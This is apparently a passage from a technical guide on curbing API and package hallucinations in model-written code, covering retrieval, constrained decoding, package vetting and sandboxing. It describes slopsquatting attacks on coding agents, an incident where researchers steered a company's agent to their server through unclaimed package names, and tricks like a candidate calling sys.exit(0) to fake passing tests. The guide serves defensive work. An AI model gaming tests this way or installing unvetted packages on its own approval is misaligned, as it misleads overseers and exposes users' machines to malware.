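Early results suggested that a model could write its own examples. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, had models write four examples for each HumanEval problem before solving it. GPT-3.5 solved 48.8% of the problems with no examples, 73.8% with human-written ones and 75.6% with its own. For GPT-4 the figures were 67.0%, 83.5% and 83.0%. The difference between human-written and model-written examples was three problems for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4.

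GPT-3.5's score fell slightly as it wrote more examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples were too simple and led the model to underestimate the task. This explanation is tentative, because the examples averaged about 7 lines, close to the 7.8 lines of the reference solutions. Mistakes in the examples may matter more. On school mathematics problems, the examples were all correct in 13 of 20 cases where the final answer was right, but in only 2 of 20 where it was wrong. However, harder problems could have caused both the faulty examples and the wrong answers.

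HumanEval requires little knowledge of libraries, so its results don't carry over to unfamiliar APIs. For those, a model's examples can contain the same hallucinations as its answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the complete documentation of ndonnx and asked for 200 tasks with solutions. Of these, 46% had obvious runtime errors, often because they called functions that didn't exist or misused real ones, and 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions. When three smaller models wrote examples for the same library, only 15% to 44% of the examples that reached the execution check passed it. Model-written examples can therefore save work, but only after a person or program has run them.

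### Choosing, counting and testing examples

The best example is usually working code from the same project that calls the functions the new task needs. It should run against the project's installed library version, since older snippets may no longer work. It should also be about as long and as careful as the code the programmer wants. If a function has an option that changes its behavior, two short examples with different settings are safer than one.

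One or two examples are a sensible start. In preliminary trials for PROBE, going from one test case to three made no meaningful difference, and *UniPar* found that a third example made results worse. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (2025) tested up to 625 examples per prompt in over 90,000 code translations. The share of translations that worked correctly peaked with 5 to 25 examples and often fell with many more. Because translation differs from writing new code, this result is a stronger reason to avoid filling the prompt than to aim for 5 to 25 examples.

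To find out whether examples help in a particular pipeline, an evaluator can run the same tasks with no example, an irrelevant example, and a relevant example of about the same length. The difference between no example and the irrelevant one estimates the effect of format, and the difference between the two examples estimates the effect of the API information. The examples should not include the solution to any test task. In their main experiments, Chen, Chen and colleagues deliberately used documentation that contained the task's answer to measure the most it could help, so the large drop they saw after deleting examples is a poor guide to everyday use.

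The evaluator should count invented references as well as passed tests, and account for the tokens the examples add. Suppose a request and its answer take 500 tokens, and two examples add 400. Five candidates with examples then use 4,500 tokens, enough for nine candidates without them, so the examples are worth including if pass@5 with them is higher than pass@9 without. This is most likely when the model doesn't know the API, because extra candidates will often repeat the same wrong name. If input tokens are cheaper than output tokens, the comparison should use equal cost instead of equal tokens, which favors the examples.

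## Giving the model the real API list or blocking calls outside it

An example snippet shows a model only the functions that appear in it. To cover the others before any code runs, a pipeline can look up the relevant documentation and add it to the prompt, or it can stop the model from writing names that the library does not contain.

### Looking up documentation

Documentation retrieval starts with a script that builds an index listing every function in the library, with its name, parameters and usually a short description. For each request, the pipeline searches this index and inserts the best matches above the code the model has to complete. For the earlier YAML program, a search for `read_lines` among the methods of Python's `Path` class would probably return `read_text` and `read_bytes`, so the model could copy a real name.

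In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval on CloudAPIBench, their set of 622 Python tasks that each need one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. Each prompt stops just before the call. A call is valid if it names the right function and its arguments fit the signature, so failures include misuse of real functions as well as calls to invented ones.

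The researchers also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94% of tasks whose function appears more than 100 times, but only 39% of tasks whose function appears ten times or fewer. For StarCoder2-3B, a much smaller model, the rates were 84% and 12%.

The next table shows how StarCoder2-3B did across all tasks when the prompt always included information about the right function.

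| Added to the prompt | Average tokens added | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 42% |
| Name only | 36 | 53% |
| Description | 79 | 53% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 87% |
| Description, name and arguments | 95 | 87% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 89% |

The list of arguments does most of the work, and the full documentation adds little for many more tokens.

A real search sometimes returns the wrong entry. Jain and colleagues simulated this with a search that found the right function only half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's share of valid calls.

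| Documentation | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 79% | 39% | 66% |
| Always | 55% | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Only when needed | 94% | 82% | 55% | 75% |

When every prompt included documentation, all three groups scored close to 50%, which is also the share of prompts that contained the right entry. GPT-4o seems to have called whatever function was documented in the prompt, even when it would have written the right call without documentation. For StarCoder2-3B, documentation made results on common calls worse unless the search found the right entry more than 80% of the time.

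In the last row, the model first writes the call without documentation. The pipeline retrieves it only if the function's name is missing from the index, or if the model gave any token in the name a probability below 0.8. The probability check can catch a real function that is wrong for the task, which the index lookup would miss. With GPT-4o, the pipeline retrieved documentation for 3% of common functions and 51% of rare ones. Selective retrieval raised the overall share of valid calls by 7 to 16 percentage points for the five models in this comparison.

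Some hosted models don't provide token probabilities, but the index lookup works without them. With StarCoder2-3B, the lookup alone kept common calls at 85% and raised rare calls from 12% to 36%. Retrieving every time raised rare calls to 46% but lowered common calls to 67%.

### Searching with the wrong guess

The index needs a good query, and the original request may not resemble the name of the function it requires. The model's first wrong guess is often closer. Eghbali and Pradel (2024), in *De-Hallucinator*, use this guess to find functions in the user's own project:

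1. A script indexes the project's functions, classes and attributes.
2. The model completes the code without help.
3. The pipeline compares the completion with the index, using a second model that represents similar pieces of code by similar lists of numbers.
4. It adds the closest entries to the prompt as comments, and the model tries again.

By default, steps 3 and 4 run three times. In one example, the model had to complete a function that returns the documents most relevant to a keyword, and it sorted them by `x.score`, which did not exist. A search with the unfinished function found only `find_by_keyword`, which the code already used, but a search with the wrong completion found `relevance(document, keyword)`, the function the task needed.

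Eghbali and Pradel tested four models with up to 15.5 billion parameters on Python completions. CodeGen 2.5 improved the most, from 8.3% of API calls exactly right without help to 11.6% after a search with the original prompt and 13.4% with the full loop. These rates are low partly because the benchmark excludes tasks that a model solved unaided. The scores also count the best of several completions, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

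In a separate experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote tests for 12 JavaScript projects, with the same token budget for each method. The average number of passing tests rose from 64.8 to 76.4. The number of tests that passed after first crashing on an apparently invented function rose from 19.3 to 31.4.

The search was still unreliable. For each model, Eghbali and Pradel inspected 20 completion tasks, which together needed 22 to 25 API calls. The revised prompts included the right function for only two to six of those calls.

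### Allowing only the project's own names

Models can still hallucinate API calls when the prompt lists the correct APIs. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* reports a preliminary study at Huawei in which four models hallucinated 13% of calls to third-party libraries but 85% of calls to the project's own functions. When the prompt included validated API references, the rate for project functions still averaged 44%.

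The paper's system, MARIN, adds information to the prompt and restricts what the model can write. The first stage, dependency mining, analyzes the project without running it. It lists the functions available at the point where the call will go and those the surrounding code already uses. It also follows the file's imports and adds a skeleton of each imported file, with class definitions, fields and function signatures but no function bodies.

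The second stage is constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that can lead to a valid name. In one Java project, the valid names were `getCurrentActivity`, `setCurrentActivity`, `setReact` and `willReact`, so the name can start only with `get`, `set` or `will`, and only `React` can follow `will`. MARIN stores these options in a prefix tree, where each path from the root spells out one valid name. A similar rule controls whether the parentheses after the name can be empty. In this project, CodeLlama 7B wrote the nonexistent `isReacting()` without help, but wrote `willReact()` with MARIN.

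An implementation should give blocked tokens a score of minus infinity. The paper's formula multiplies their scores by zero, so a blocked token would rank above an allowed token whose score is negative.

The benchmark has 416 calls from 98 Java projects. The table shows average results for six models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, separating calls in the first half of a function from later ones.

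| Method | Hallucinated, early | Hallucinated, late | Exactly right, early | Exactly right, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70% | 67% | 25% | 25% |
| Similar code from the project | 56% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| De-Hallucinator, one round | 62% | 63% | 33% | 29% |
| MARIN | 17% | 12% | 76% | 67% |

MARIN is supposed to block invented names, yet a hallucination rate of 12% to 17% remains. For every model and method, this rate and the share of calls with the right name add up to between 100% and 104%, so the rate seems to count almost any call other than the expected one. Many of the remaining cases are therefore probably real functions that are wrong for the task. The 44% in the preliminary study may include such functions too.

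Most of the improvement came from the better prompt. When the prompt already contained the full project information, constrained decoding lowered the hallucination rate by about 12 points. MARIN as a whole added only about 0.02 seconds per call to the model's own time. On 109 calls from Huawei's internal projects, MARIN cut the hallucination rate for two proprietary models from about 85% to about 25%. All these tests were easier than writing a program, because the model only had to complete one call at a known position.

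### Checking names while the model writes

When a model writes a whole program, a checker can look for impossible names as they appear. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, built one from Pyright, a tool that analyzes Python code for editors. The process works as follows:

1. The model adds a token.
2. The checker looks for a name in the unfinished program that no later text could make valid.
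3. If it finds one, the software bans that sequence of tokens, deletes some of the text and lets the model continue from there.

Because the program is incomplete, the checker must not reject code that could still become valid. In `example(foo.bar`, `foo` may look undefined, but the model could still add `for foo in items)`, which would define it, so the checker accepts the text for now.

Plain constrained decoding deletes only the last token, which can commit the model to an unlikely continuation. Suppose a model writes two letters, each equally likely to be A or B, and the checker bans AA. The other three pairs should each have a probability of one third. But plain constrained decoding turns every AA into AB, which raises the probability of AB to one half. AB would still get about one half even if the model almost never wrote B after A.

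An older method, ASAp, deletes everything and starts again, which keeps the probabilities right but takes more computation. Approximately Aligned Decoding goes back part of the way. Starting from the first token, it keeps each token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the token's probability before the ban and $p_{\text{new}}$ its probability after it. At the first token that it doesn't keep, the model picks a replacement and continues from there.

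In the example, the ban lowers the probability of a first A from 1/2 to 1/3, so the method keeps that A two thirds of the time. AB gets a probability of 42%, between the ideal 33% and the 50% from plain constrained decoding. The advantage is much larger if the model writes B after A only once in 10,000 times. AB then gets about 0.015%, close to the ideal 0.01%, while plain constrained decoding still gives it 50%.

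Melcer and colleagues tested these methods on BigCodeBench with two sizes of StarCoder2. The last column shows how many times the 15B model ran per token of final output.

| Method | Passed, 7B | No name error, 7B | Passed, 15B | No name error, 15B | Generation cost, 15B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20.2% | 92.7% | 30.6% | 95.0% | 1.000 |
| Plain constrained decoding | 20.3% | 95.2% | 30.8% | 97.1% | 1.001 |
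| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 20.8% | 96.7% | 31.6% | 98.0% | 1.016 |
| ASAp | 21.0% | 96.8% | 31.6% | 98.0% | 1.113 |

For the 15B model, the restrictions changed at least one program on about a fifth of the tasks. On those tasks, Approximately Aligned Decoding raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 25.9% and the share of programs without a name error from 83.1% to 97.6%. Its generation ratio was 1.08. This ratio doesn't include the time that Pyright takes.

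Across all tasks, name errors fell by three points for the 15B model, but the pass rate rose by only one, so most of the programs that no longer had a name error probably failed for another reason. The name-error figures also leave out some hallucinations. An invented method usually raises an `AttributeError`, which the study did not count, and some programs crash before they reach the invented name. The researchers listed the available imports in every prompt, so the results show little about invented packages.

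Constrained decoding requires control over how the software picks tokens. Hosted services often don't let users add a checker to that step, so the method is mainly an option for teams that run their own models.

### When a real name is the wrong call

Blocking an invented name doesn't tell the model which function it should have used. If a model starts with `get` in the `willReact` example, the prefix tree leaves only `getCurrentActivity`, which is real but does something else. Such a call can be worse than an invented one because it may run without an error.

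The `relevance` example has a similar problem. The final completion, which Eghbali and Pradel mark as correct, calls `relevance(keyword, doc)`, although the function's signature puts the document first. Both arguments are strings, so neither a list of names nor a type checker would catch the swap.

Models also misuse functions whose documentation they have just received. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the documentation for exactly the functions each task needed. On tasks for ndonnx, the recent array library from the previous section, pass rates rose by 21 to 33 points but stayed below 60%. One failed program called `ndx.average`, which did not exist. Another used the real function `sum` as if it returned a mean. Constrained decoding could block `average`, but catching the misuse of `sum` would take a test with a known answer.

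Checking calls against function signatures can catch some of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe an ndonnx program that called `where` with one argument, although the signature in the prompt had three. A checker that compares arguments as well as names would reject that call.

### Agents that search for themselves

A coding agent is a model that can search files, run commands and edit code on its own, so it can decide when to consult documentation. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent system on 300 tasks across five fast-changing Python frameworks, including LangChain. The system lists the libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation, and extracts import lines and short examples. After the model writes the program, a validator compares it with that material and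 requests corrections.

The system reduced library errors by 38% to 55% across five models, compared with a direct request. These errors include outdated, missing and unused imports as well as invented ones. GPT-5's total fell from 168 to 104, and its invented libraries from 28 to 11. The share of GPT-5's programs counted as "correct" rose from 81% to 85%, but a program only had to compile to count, whether or not it did what the task required.

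In an ablation with DeepSeek-V3, the full system made 114 library errors, the version without documentation search made 177, and prompting the model directly produced 196. Documentation search seems to be the most useful part, but removing it also leaves the validator with nothing to compare the program against. The system also automatically installs missing packages if they exist on PyPI, which exposes it to slopsquatting.

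In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave agents a searchable copy of an optimization tool's documentation. On six scheduling problems, 59.3% of the agents' scripts ran correctly as generated, compared with 14.8% of scripts from a direct request. The agents also split the work into stages, so documentation may explain only part of the gain.

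Agents don't always consult a library's source or documentation, even when both are installed locally. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, given minimal instructions, never opened the library in 24% of trials. All of these trials involved well-known libraries, and 92% of the resulting programs still imported them, so the model was working from memory.

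When agents did search, 64% to 87% of their search terms looked like code names, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. They mostly checked names they already remembered or had guessed. Clearer instructions helped. When the prompt told Luna to read the documentation first and match each requirement to a library function, it almost always opened the library. Its programs used 78% of the library names in the reference solution, up from 55% with minimal instructions.

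A careless search can also lead to redundant code. In one trial, an agent checked whether a text-search library supported stemming, which reduces words to their roots. It kept only the first 100 lines of results, missed the relevant entry and concluded that the library had no stemming. It scored 0 on the task, while six attempts with more reasoning effort used the built-in feature and scored 79 to 96 out of 100.

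Language servers, which give editors the location of a function's definition and the arguments it takes, offer agents more precise lookups. In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), one tool returns the source of a named function and another lists the errors in a file. An agent can therefore check names after writing a file, even when it uses a hosted model. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that existing tools and papers claim that language servers save tokens without measuring the savings.

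### Public, private and new libraries

Selective retrieval suits established public libraries best, because a model's memory of common functions is usually better than the results of a mediocre search.

A private library is missing from the training data, so the model needs the real signatures every time, taken directly from the code. Teams that run their own model can add constrained decoding, and others can check the result with a language server. Saving records of earlier runs also helps. Li and colleagues kept working calls, notes on past mistakes and warnings about invented names, and added the relevant ones to later prompts. This raised pass rates by 18 points on average over retrieval alone.

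For a newly released library, documentation works best when it includes an example. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 1,670 tasks with new or changed functions, all of which the model had failed three times without help. It solved 43% when given the function's name and parameters, 67% when given examples, and about 70% when given both. Parameter lists did better in CloudAPIBench, probably because that benchmark checked only the form of a single call, while the programs in NovelAPIBench had to run.

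Adding a function's signature to the examples helps more when an existing function has changed than when the function is entirely new. It raised the pass rate from 61% to 71% for changed functions, but by less than one point for new ones. Retrieving five entries worked worse than supplying only the right one, even when the right one was among the five, so the prompt should contain as few entries as possible.

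The index has to match the library version the project installs, because a function from the latest documentation may not exist in an older release. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which covers over 16,000 APIs across 29 library versions, builds its lists from both the documentation and the running library. A team can do the same by installing the project's exact version and listing its APIs.

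## Checking package names before anything is installed

When a model invents a function, the program usually stops with an error. An invented package can do harm before the program starts, because installing a package can run code that comes with it. A pipeline that installs whatever packages the model names and then tests the program can therefore infect the machine, so the names need to be checked before anything is installed.

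pip's *Secure installs* page, part of the documentation for Python's standard installer, warns that installing normally involves running arbitrary code from the package. Some packages contain a setup script that can run even when pip only downloads them, according to Cisco Talos' *The serpents tongue luring the python out of its den*. npm also ran install scripts automatically until version 12, which came out in July 2026. As GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, the new version runs only the scripts that a project has allowed.

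Blocking install scripts doesn't make an unknown package safe, since the rest of its code can run as soon as a program imports it. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* describes 789 npm packages, discovered in August 2026, whose malicious code runs during installation or import.

Automatic repair adds to the risk if the pipeline responds to a `ModuleNotFoundError` by installing the missing package and running the program again. If the model invented the name and an attacker has registered it, the second run may well succeed, but the attacker's code runs too. A sandbox limits the damage during testing, but the finished program will still need the same package on every developer's machine.

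### How slopsquatting works

Attackers have long registered misspelled versions of popular package names and waited for someone to mistype one. Slopsquatting relies on models' mistakes instead. The attacker finds a name that models tend to invent, publishes a malicious package under it, and waits for a person or an agent to follow a model's suggestion. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word and Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, with popularizing it.

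The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *We Have a Package for You!* by repeating prompts that had produced an invented package. Their summary of the study, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), reports that about 45% of the invented names came back every time and about 60% came back at least once in ten repeats. Repeating a prompt is therefore a poor way to check whether a package is real. Asking the model to check its own suggestions works better, but even the best models in the study identified only about 80% of the names they had invented.

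### Invented packages in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Aleksandr Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all its earlier numbers and covers 199,840 answers. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. The last column of the table recalculates the second rate without refusals, which here include answers with no usable code.

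| Model | Invented share of mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refusals | Answers with an invented package, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

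When refusals are excluded, GPT-5.4-mini has only the third lowest program-level rate. Even this adjusted figure may be misleading, because the prompts it refused may differ from those it answered. Churilov also ran this model with minimal reasoning to save money.

All five models invented Python packages more often (4.4–6.0% of mentions) than JavaScript packages (1.7–2.9%), the reverse of what Spracklen and colleagues had found.

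Earlier versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, which caused many false alarms. For version 4, Churilov looked up each name in the live registries and removed 296 of the 1,394 names that Claude Haiku 4.5 had apparently invented. Of the removed names, 189 were correct import names of real packages, like `yaml` for PyYAML. Another 51 were names of packages that already existed when the model wrote the code, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. An import name still counted as invented if a model's response also included an instruction to install it and no package had that name. Some false alarms probably remain, because the table that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 names.

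The best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a hallucination rate of 3.59%, almost the same as Claude Haiku 4.5. The clearest change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, now does about as well as commercial models. The comparison is approximate because Spracklen and colleagues also asked models to list and recommend packages, while Churilov only read the install commands and imports in the models' answers. The corrections also apply only to the newer figures.

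Small open models may still do much worse. Djire and colleagues tested seven defenses, and the best one, adding retrieved package information to the prompt, only lowered the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, so it doesn't replace checking package names before installation.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript, so one malicious package under one of these names could reach users of several AI companies. Fifty-four of the names differ by one character from the name of a real package. Attackers can't register all 104, because four of the npm names begin with an organization's reserved prefix and PyPI prohibits some names. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from tutorials that refer to packages by informal names, but did not test this.

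### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026, which allowed a test of whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Within about six months, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group.

In the main comparison, which accounted for how common and how long the names were, people had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% interval rules out publication increasing the registration rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so a widely read list could have a larger effect.

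Some of these registrations were probably harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. One package contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

As a rough estimate, if 3% of programs contain an invented package name and someone registers 1% of those names, about 3 in 10,000 programs would contain a name that someone registered after the model suggested it. The risk for any one program is small, but a company whose agents write 10,000 programs a month would produce about three such programs each month.

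The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once belonged to malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with harmless placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist.

### Incidents in 2026

Agent skills, which are files of instructions that coding agents load and follow, can spread hallucinated package names. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces a nonexistent npm package, `react-codeshift`, to a batch of 47 model-written skills that appeared on GitHub in October 2025. The name combines parts of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered it as a harmless package, 237 repositories contained instructions to run it.

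After a burst of downloads by automated scanners on the first day, the package had one to four downloads a day, and no one was harmed. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills, though download counts alone can't show whether an agent or a person requested the package.

Official documentation can also name packages that nobody has registered. Some companies publish `llms.txt` files, which describe their websites or products for AI agents. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found unclaimed references in such files on 120 domains. They registered one of the names and got a Fortune 500 company's coding agent to contact a server they controlled, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). Such names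 may be outdated rather than invented, but the risk is the same. A pipeline that adds documentation to the prompt should therefore also check the packages named in that documentation.

Agents also invent the names of other things they download. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the resulting attack HalluSquatting. In the worst cases, models invented repository addresses in 85% of requests to copy a code repository, and skill names in 100% of requests to install a skill. Tests on widely used coding assistants showed that an attacker could use such names to run code on the user's computer. Since a package check doesn't cover repositories or skills, the user should give the agent the full address.

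Some incidents called slopsquatting may not involve package names invented by a model. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) describes 88 npm packages, published between November 2025 and February 2026, that collected data about the computers that installed them. Misal and Raj call this slopsquatting because the names were plausible and unclaimed, but they don't show that any model had suggested them. The packages' author told the researchers there was no malicious intent and removed the data-collecting code.

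### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

A package can exist and still be the wrong one. For *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and found that all four existed on PyPI in September 2026. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012.

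Similar cases made up a large share of the warnings in *Names Can Hurt*, which tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Its detector flagged 179 of 823 package references. About half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI, and the rest existed but had suspicious metadata. Some of these flags may be false alarms. The most common name in the second group was `pil`, with 36 flags, and `PIL` is the correct import name for the Pillow package.

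A registry lookup will find a package name that a model invented once an attacker has registered it. A quick look at the package may not help either, because an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a realistic GitHub page, according to Spracklen and colleagues. The model's description of the package can also be wrong. One model in the benchmark of Dasu and colleagues attributed a fictional package to Microsoft.

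A missing name can also be harmless, as the table shows.

| Name in the code | On the public registry? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| `import yaml` | Doesn't matter, because the package is PyYAML | Accept if the project has approved PyYAML |
| `pip install tabula`, for PDF tables | Yes | Reject and consider `tabula-py` |
| An npm package removed as malware | Yes, as a placeholder | Reject |
| A company's internal package | No | Install it only from the company's own registry |

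The last case needs care because an attacker can publish a package with the same name on the public registry, and the installer may download that one instead.

### What to check, and in what order

Before the checks, a script should collect every package that the code, its install commands or the agent's instructions would install. It should then convert import names to install names and drop standard-library modules and the project's own files.

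The script first compares the remaining names with the project's list of approved packages. In the earlier YAML example, PyYAML would pass and `fastyamlparser` would not. An attacker can add a package to PyPI but not to this list. But the list offers no protection if the pipeline automatically approves every package that installs successfully.

Approved packages also need pinned versions, so that the installer can't switch to a newer release without review. A hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, ensures that the installer accepts only the exact file that someone approved. The following pip command requires hashes for every package and its dependencies:

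```bash
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The `--only-binary` option also blocks source packages, so no setup script runs. The hashes have to be in the project's requirements file, because the ones PyPI supplies with a download don't protect against tampering. A hash also can't show that the approved file was safe.

An npm project should save its list of allowed install scripts with its code. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), version 12 also blocks dependencies from Git repositories and outside web addresses unless the project allows them. The PhantomRaven packages loaded their data-collecting code from an outside web address.

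For a package that is not on the list, the next check is its age and history. Installers can refuse recent releases, which gives other people time to find malware. npm has a `min-release-age` setting and pip has `--uploaded-prior-to`. Willison (2026) lists both, along with similar options in other tools. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package manager trends* that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has waited three days by default since August 2026. Nesbitt also mentions an old version of pnpm, another JavaScript installer, that ignored its minimum-age setting, so it is worth testing that the installer rejects a new release.

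Waiting briefly before installing a new release works well when an attacker takes over a real package. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* reports that malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript package, were discovered about three hours after release. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that waiting one day would have prevented harm in all the recent incidents it examined.

Waiting a few days may not be enough for an invented name, because possibly nobody else is watching the package. In March 2026, 81 of the 88 PhantomRaven packages were still on npm, although the first had appeared in November. If the model named a new dependency from memory, a stricter rule is to use the cutoff from *Importing Phantoms* and treat any package newer than the model's training data as invented.

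An old package can still be the wrong one, as `tabula` shows, so the reviewer should also look at its release history and its publisher's other work. A new account with only a few packages is a reason for caution. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* found that the attackers spread their packages across many such accounts.

The script should then search for the name in OSV, a public database that includes records of malicious packages. The search should cover every version, including those the registry has removed. It would have flagged all 23 names with a malware history in Churilov's study. But a clean result is weak evidence that a new package is safe, because a record appears only after someone has found the malware.

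Finally, a person should decide whether to approve any package that is still unfamiliar. The reviewer needs to see the task, the exact install name and the results of the earlier checks. They should find the package through the official website of the software it belongs to, rather than through a link from the model. The reviewer should also consider whether the standard library or an approved package can do the same job. An agent should not be able to approve its own request. When someone runs an npm tool that isn't installed, npm asks for confirmation before downloading it, but Eriksen notes that agents answer yes.

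## Running candidates in a sandbox and discarding or repairing failures

Execution-based filtering samples several candidates for one request, runs them in a sandbox with the approved packages installed, and discards those that crash or fail tests. It exposes most invented names on the lines that run. A wrong candidate can still get through (a false pass), and how often that happens depends mainly on the tests.

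### From candidates to survivors

For a small function such as `load_numbers` from the YAML example, the steps are:

1. **Sample.** The model writes perhaps five candidates, with enough randomness that they differ. A script removes exact duplicates.
2. **Parse.** A parser reads each candidate without running it and rejects broken syntax. Programs that hit the token limit often fail here.
3. **Resolve names.** A script compares the imports with the approved list, and a static analyzer looks for undefined variables and missing methods.
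4. **Run.** The sandbox imports the file, then calls the function with a valid input.
5. **Test.** The sandbox runs tests with known answers.
6. **Decide.** The pipeline keeps the survivors and either discards the rest or sends them back to the model with the error message.

The checks that need little compute come first, so a candidate with a missing bracket is rejected before it reaches the sandbox. The pipeline should also run a program known to work in the same sandbox. If that program fails too, the fault is in the setup rather than in the candidates.

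### Sandbox settings

The command below uses Docker, a common tool for running containers. The image, here named `project-image`, already contains Python and the approved packages.

```bash
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=64m \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  -v "$PWD/candidate:/work:ro" -w /work project-image \
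  timeout -s KILL 15 python run_tests.py
```

With no network, the candidate can't send data out or download anything, so an invented package causes an import error even if an attacker has registered the name. The candidate can read its own folder but write only to a 64 MB temporary one. It gets 512 MB of memory, one processor, 64 processes and 15 seconds. These limits are a starting point, and a sensible time limit is several times what the working program needs.

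Published experiments often use less isolation. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran each program in a separate Python process with a limit of 15 seconds per test case. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) also used separate processes, with limits of 30 seconds for contest problems and 3 seconds for a quick filter. A time limit stops an endless loop, but a separate process can still use the network and the disk. Memory and process limits matter too. Orlanski and colleagues' attempts to profile code from their two larger models repeatedly hung a machine with 64 cores and 256 GB of memory.

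The folder should contain no passwords or access keys, and each candidate needs a fresh container so that files left by one can't affect the next. A container shares the host's operating-system kernel, so a virtual machine is safer for code that may be malicious. The pipeline should also check how many tests finished, because a candidate that calls `sys.exit(0)` can end the test process early with the exit code for success.

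### Which hallucinations surface at each stage

Python doesn't look up most names until it reaches the line that uses them, so each stage exposes different hallucinations.

| Stage | What it exposes | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Broken or unfinished syntax | Every invented name, because invented names are valid syntax |
| Resolving names | Missing packages, undefined variables, some invented methods and arguments | Methods of objects whose type the analyzer can't work out |
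| Importing the file | Missing packages and modules, invented names in top-level code | Invented names inside functions |
| Calling the function | Undefined variables, invented methods and wrong arguments on the lines that run | Branches that the input doesn't reach |
| Tests with known answers | Wrong results | Untested cases, false comments, needless code |

The following version of `load_numbers` passes any test that uses a valid file of numbers, although it has three faults.

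```python
def load_numbers(path: str) -> list[float]:
    """Read a YAML list of any length in constant memory."""
    cache = {}
    try:
        return yaml.safe_load(Path(path).read_text())
    except yaml.YAMLError as error:
        raise ValueError(error.short_message())
```

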